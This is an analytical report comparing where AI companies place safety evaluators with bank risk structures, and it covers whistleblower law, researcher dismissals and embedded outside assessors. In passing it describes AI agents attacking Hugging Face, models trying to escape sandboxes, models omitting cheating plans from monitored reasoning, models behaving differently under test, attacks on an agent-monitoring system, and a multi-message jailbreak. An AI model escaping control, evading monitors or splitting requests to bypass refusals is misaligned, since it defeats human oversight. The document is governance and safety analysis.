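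The headline about an "AI safety team" also makes the change sound larger than it was. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, still leads its technical teams working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Google therefore has safety researchers inside the laboratory and responsibility staff outside it. This arrangement can work well if the two groups share evidence and the outside group can hold up a launch, but the reports about the move do not say that the outside group has that power.

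OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the model builders and Google moved some of its staff further away, but neither put them in a department whose main job is independent oversight of risk. Embedding versus separation is therefore too simple a description of these moves. OpenAI's staff gained access to the model builders but now share a boss with researchers, while Google's staff may have lost some of that access and may now report to a boss who has different reasons to dislike bad news.

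### Earlier reorganisations

Other companies had made similar moves before. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. In banking terms, it cut a team that resembled line 1.5 and kept one more like a second line. That November, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products.

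At OpenAI, one team used to deal with the misuse of existing models while another, Superalignment, worked on the safety of future models far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and spread its work across other research groups.

The person who owns a risk sometimes also writes the rules for it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI products, recently wrote the company's draft code of conduct for keeping advanced models under human control, according to Observer. At a bank, a head of payments could usefully draft a payments rule because she knows the process, but the bank would expect the risk function to have the final say.

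Frequent reorganisation weakens any reporting line. An evaluator who reports to an independent executive this year may work for the head of research next year, and may hesitate to antagonise her in the meantime. Reorganisation also loses knowledge, because a new manager may not know what the training team promised her predecessor. A company that wants its safety staff to speak freely would do well to keep the same structure for several years, or at least to let its board decide when to change it.

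### What safety staff gain from working in research

The best argument for embedding safety staff is that some problems are much easier to prevent than to repair. The *Managing frontier AI risk* post gives the example of a model that writes down its reasoning before it acts. A monitoring system can catch a plan to cheat on a task if the model writes the plan down, but it has much less evidence if the model leaves the plan out. Some training methods may teach a model to leave such plans out, and a reviewer who sees only the finished model cannot easily undo this. A safety researcher on the training team can object before anyone uses the method.

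Embedded staff also know what to test. Suppose the training team changes the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who attends the team's weekly meeting can check the next day whether the model refuses a dangerous request split into several smaller ones, and fixing any problem may take three days. A separate evaluator who first gets the model two weeks before launch may not know that anything changed. If she does find the problem, the company has to train the model further and repeat every other safety test, because further training can change behaviour that had already passed.

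Some tests are almost impossible to run from outside the research organisation. OpenAI describes tests in which its strongest models try to escape from the sandboxes that hold models during training, reach the internet or contact other agents. Whoever runs these tests needs detailed knowledge of the company's internal systems and permission to attack them. A company could give a separate risk department that access, but it would also have to hire people who can use it.

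### What they lose

Launch pressure affects embedded staff most. They see how hard their colleagues have worked to meet a date, and may have helped to set it. If the whole group shares an objective such as "release the model by June", an evaluator who finds a flaw in May puts his own performance review at risk along with everyone else's. The formal models of monitoring and the survey of controllers both give reasons to expect some people in his position to keep quiet or soften what they say.

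He could weaken a finding without hiding anything. He could describe the split-request problem as "a limitation for future work", or test only requests of three messages, which the model refuses. Fear of dismissal would make this more likely. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 for what it said was mishandling sensitive information, and that they warned the decision could discourage others from speaking openly.

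A simple calculation shows how the two sides trade off. Suppose an embedded evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing a serious flaw and, if he notices it, a 60% chance of reporting it in full. The people who decide on the launch then learn about 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of such flaws. A separate evaluator with less access but more freedom might notice only 50% and report 90% of those, which gives 45%. In general, embedding does better if

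*dₑ* × *rₑ* > *dₛ* × *rₛ*,

where *d* is the chance of noticing a flaw, *r* is the chance of reporting it in full, and the subscripts stand for the embedded and the separate evaluator. With these numbers, the embedded evaluator has to report more than about 56% of what he notices.

Nobody has measured these chances at any AI company, and the example shows only that neither placement is automatically better. Employing both evaluators would reveal about 71% of the flaws if their work is independent, because both would fail to report 0.52 × 0.55, or about 29%, of them. But the company could reach 72% with the embedded evaluator alone by raising his reporting rate to 90%. It might do this by automatically sending his raw test results to the launch review body before his manager edits them. That would cost far less than a second team, although it wouldn't help with tests he decides not to run.

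OpenAI's behaviour after the July merger is some evidence that a company with embedded safety staff can still halt training or a release. It paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this came after OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, which drew so much attention that OpenAI might have become more cautious under almost any structure. OpenAI has not said who first proposed the pauses. The case supports embedding if an embedded evaluator did, but it is weak evidence about the evaluators if the board or outside critics forced the decision.

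### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Large American banks have government examiners assigned to them all year, who can read internal documents and require fixes. AI companies have no such examiners. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as embedded assessors, but researchers complained that the access was narrow, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics. An examiner may still find a problem that a bank's control unit and risk function both miss, whereas at an AI company the evaluator and the launch review body may be the last to check a model before its public release.

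Banks and AI companies also differ in who bears the losses. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion of its own money on Archegos, so its managers had a financial reason to want better warnings, even if they ignored the ones they got. If criminals use a model to attack a power company, most of the damage falls on the power company and its customers. The AI company may face lawsuits and lose business, but it probably won't pay for all the damage. An executive who considers only the company's own losses will therefore approve some launches that are bad for everyone else, so an AI company needs someone outside research more than a bank needs someone outside the business unit.

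Testing is also less conclusive. The payments tester could list every payment above £1 million and say exactly what counted as a failure. An evaluator has no list of everything that users might type. Even if the model refuses every request in a large random sample from a collection, the evaluator learns little about kinds of requests that nobody thought to include. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the abilities found in a one-off test as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The *Preparedness Framework* adds that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, a problem the payments tester did not have.

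This makes judgement more important, and judgement is easier to skew than a count. Two honest people can disagree about whether a weakness found in ten messages is serious, so an evaluator who wants to please his manager can choose the milder view without saying anything false. A second opinion from someone who reports to a different manager is more useful here than it was for the 90 payments, where anyone could check the records.

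Harm can also begin before a launch review. A new payment service cannot lose customers' money until they use it, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing. For the most dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during a model's development. A launch committee that meets shortly before release is too late for such risks, so the staff monitoring training have to be able to stop it or, within hours, reach someone who can.

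The hardest difference to fix is the shortage of experts. A bank that wants a stronger risk function can hire from other banks, auditors and supervisors, where thousands of people know how to test a control. Schuett wrote in 2022 that AI risk management was still a very new profession, and that companies mostly had to train AI experts in risk or risk experts in AI. Many of the people who understand how a new model might fail are on the team that trained it. If a company has six people who can run the split-request test properly and moves three to a separate department, the training team will find fewer flaws early on, and the three who leave will know less about each new model.

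A company in that position could leave all six in research but limit what their managers control. The launch review body could choose some of the tests, receive all the results directly and have a veto over any dismissal or poor rating. It would need at least one or two members who can read the results without help from the team that built the model, and the company would have to pay them well enough that they do not go back to building models.

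## Dissent, dismissal and outside evaluators in AI companies

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model will help with a break-in if the user spreads the request over ten messages. The research lead accepts the finding but decides to release the model on time anyway, which the evaluator thinks is dangerous. He can keep arguing with her, go to the company's safety advisory body, write to the board, report to a regulator or tell the public. People later in this list usually have less at stake in the launch, but they also know less about the model, and he risks more by going to them.

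### Where an evaluator can take an objection

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where much of an evaluator's legal protection comes from SB 53. This state law on advanced AI took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

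His manager, the research lead, can act fastest. She could order more training this afternoon, and SB 53 protects reports to anyone with authority over the employee. But she has already made up her mind, so he probably needs new evidence, such as a test showing that the same trick works for requests about biological weapons.

A safety advisory body can review the finding again, although some of its members may also want the launch to go ahead. SB 53 protects reports to another safety employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. That probably includes some members of such a body but not all. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay but cannot impose one.

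The board has more power. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run a channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. A quarterly summary may come too late for a model due out in six weeks. And if only six people at the company can run the split-request test, an anonymous report about it does little to hide who wrote it.

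The evaluator can also report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority with the same protection. But SB 53 does not require official approval before a model is released, so this route is better for punishing a company than for stopping a launch. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face about four months earlier was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

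Anyone can speak publicly, but SB 53 does not list journalists or outside researchers among the people who may receive a protected report. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reports that, until 2024, OpenAI also made departing staff choose between criticising the company and keeping shares they had already earned. It then dropped the terms and promised not to enforce them.

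Publicity cannot halt a launch by itself, but it can bring in lawmakers and customers who have some influence over the company. Employees are safer speaking out in a large group, because a company would find it much harder to dismiss hundreds of people than one evaluator. In 2026, for example, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development.

An evaluator who loses his job can sue. Under SB 53, he must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule favours employees, but a case may take years, and by then the model he objected to will probably be obsolete.

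### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, who published an open letter to its safety oversight bodies the following week, on 8 October 2026. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their work and disputes the company's reasons for dismissing them.

Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Mikita Balesni tested models for behaviour their developers did not intend, and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Before joining OpenAI, he was a founding member of Apollo Research, another organisation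 that evaluates AI models.

According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she opened a sensitive email by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

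The three deny leaking to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also say OpenAI never asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board.

The three researchers say OpenAI told them little about why it fired them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak says someone told him verbally that it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's reason was the executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

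OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a note reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders say a thorough investigation found that the three had violated "clear policies" on sensitive information, and also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes. They add that OpenAI is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

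Independent reporting has not settled the dispute. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the company was not more specific. OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies the employees had broken.

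The most obvious conflict is over the rules, which OpenAI calls clear and the letter describes as unfinished, at least for the investigation. Someone with access to the policies, their dates and the messages to METR could probably tell which description is more accurate. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for all three, although any member who had discussed Balesni's work with him should leave that part to someone else.

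SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed the three, but it may not help them much. The law does not protect disclosures to METR, which is neither a government authority nor a manager. It is more likely to protect Korbak's warnings inside the company, if they went to people with the right authority and concerned a serious enough danger. In the letter, the three mention no report to the Attorney General.

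Even if OpenAI had good reasons, a cautious employee who cannot tell what they were will avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including the parts that were useful and allowed. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his description. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but frightened employees are unlikely to give their names to a reporter.

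Earlier dismissals make OpenAI's assurances harder to accept. In 2024 it dismissed two members of its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, finds him credible but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself this time.

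### Talking to outsiders under unclear rules

Staff who work with outside evaluators are in an unusual position because sharing information is part of their job and can also get them dismissed. A payments tester who sends a list of failed approvals to the risk function keeps it inside the bank. But Korbak's counterparts at METR worked for another organisation, and they needed detailed answers to investigate well.

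Unclear rules create the most risk for the employees who communicate most. As an invented example, suppose each message to an outside evaluator has a 0.1% chance that the company will later call it a breach. An employee who sends 10 messages a month for six months has about a 6% chance of at least one alleged breach. The main technical contact, who sends 200 a month, has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Because of this risk, an employee might answer fewer questions even if he intends to follow the rules.

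Written rules would help. A company could list what staff may share with a named evaluator, appoint someone to answer borderline questions within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who followed the answer. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and said this was so nobody would have to guess.

OpenAI has since made some of its rules more explicit. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, has a section on employee discussions and "attestation", the company's formal confirmation of something an employee has told an evaluator. Under the terms for Apollo Research, evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR.

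This makes it clearer what an employee is allowed to do, but it prevents him from raising a concern privately. The evaluator who disagrees with his research lead about the split-request flaw could not mention it to Apollo unless he was on the list or was willing for OpenAI to know. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR had proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with staff.

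The list also limits what evaluators can find by chance. Suppose 3 people in a 60-person department know about a flaw and the evaluators may speak to 10 of the 60. A random 10 would include at least one of those 3 only about 43% of the time, and a company that wanted to hide the flaw could list 10 people who don't know about it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

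Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, as the first step in a plan to slow the development of advanced models. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Neither company was complying with an audit law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require an outside audit. A company can therefore comply by reporting that outside evaluators did very little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and that evaluators often get too little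 access, information and time. The White House accord of September 2026, in which the companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary.

The resulting arrangements differ a good deal, and the resident examiners at large banks make a useful comparison.

| Evaluators | Who pays them | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, which accepts no payment for risk assessments | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Their findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
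| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results for released models, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Resident examiners at a large US bank | The supervisor | Any bank records they need, by law | Very little, because examination findings are confidential |

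Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic. They are kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share the architecture when the need is great enough. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

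These terms are better than those METR worked under earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. Days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The fee may not matter much to a company as large as Accenture, but the joint business could make it reluctant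 to embarrass Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

A non-profit evaluator that refuses payment still faces some pressure, because the companies choose who evaluates them. If it publishes an unfavourable report, it could lose its access, which it may value more than a fee. METR also receives free use of the companies' models for its research.

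OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. It started with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive those results in the full report.

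The six people from Apollo have four months to examine whether models could work against their developers without anyone noticing. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), say OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

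Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks, with some reason, that this looks like contract work, but the work may still make the models safer.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had a say in much of what the assessors would investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

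The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. METR can set its own priorities within an assessment of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The assessment's scope is smaller than METR had proposed, but no public evidence shows whether the dismissals affected it.

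Outside evaluators have found problems that companies missed. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both non-profits, reported on three weeks they had spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence that a small team with access can help, although the team chose only one system to attack.

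Evaluators can also change what a company tells the public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI systems that automate research. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. An appendix lists the differences, so readers can see how METR's opinion developed while it was dealing with Anthropic.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how little time evaluators may have. Three outside researchers were initially invited to OpenAI for two days and ended up spending six there. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details. With six weeks, the researchers could have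 checked more of the results themselves.

### What happened to a resident bank examiner

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a supervisor can legally compel a bank to hand over its records, whereas METR can only report a company's refusal. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings rarely become public.

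Bank examiners also have more people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Six people will miss things, but they can still examine a few important claims well if they choose them carefully.

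Disputes over independence can arise even when examiners are not paid by the company they examine. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to work inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors at the New York Fed pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a judge later dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

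Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one, examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and another bank. A senior Fed official had called the deal "legal but shady", and one examiner worries that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

The recordings cannot show why the New York Fed dismissed Segarra, but they show that examiners can soften their questions to protect a relationship. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a manager tells a strict monitor less, and an examiner in the recordings considered being less strict for that reason. He worried that Goldman would tell him less even though it did not pay him and the law gave his employer access to the bank's records. METR has more reason to worry, because Anthropic and OpenAI can decide not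 to invite it back.

A company could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing evaluators access for a fixed term, such as two years, and letting only its board end the agreement early, and only if it publishes its reasons. Evaluators could also rotate, as bank examiners do, although a team of six that replaced two people at a time would always have some members still learning how the company works.
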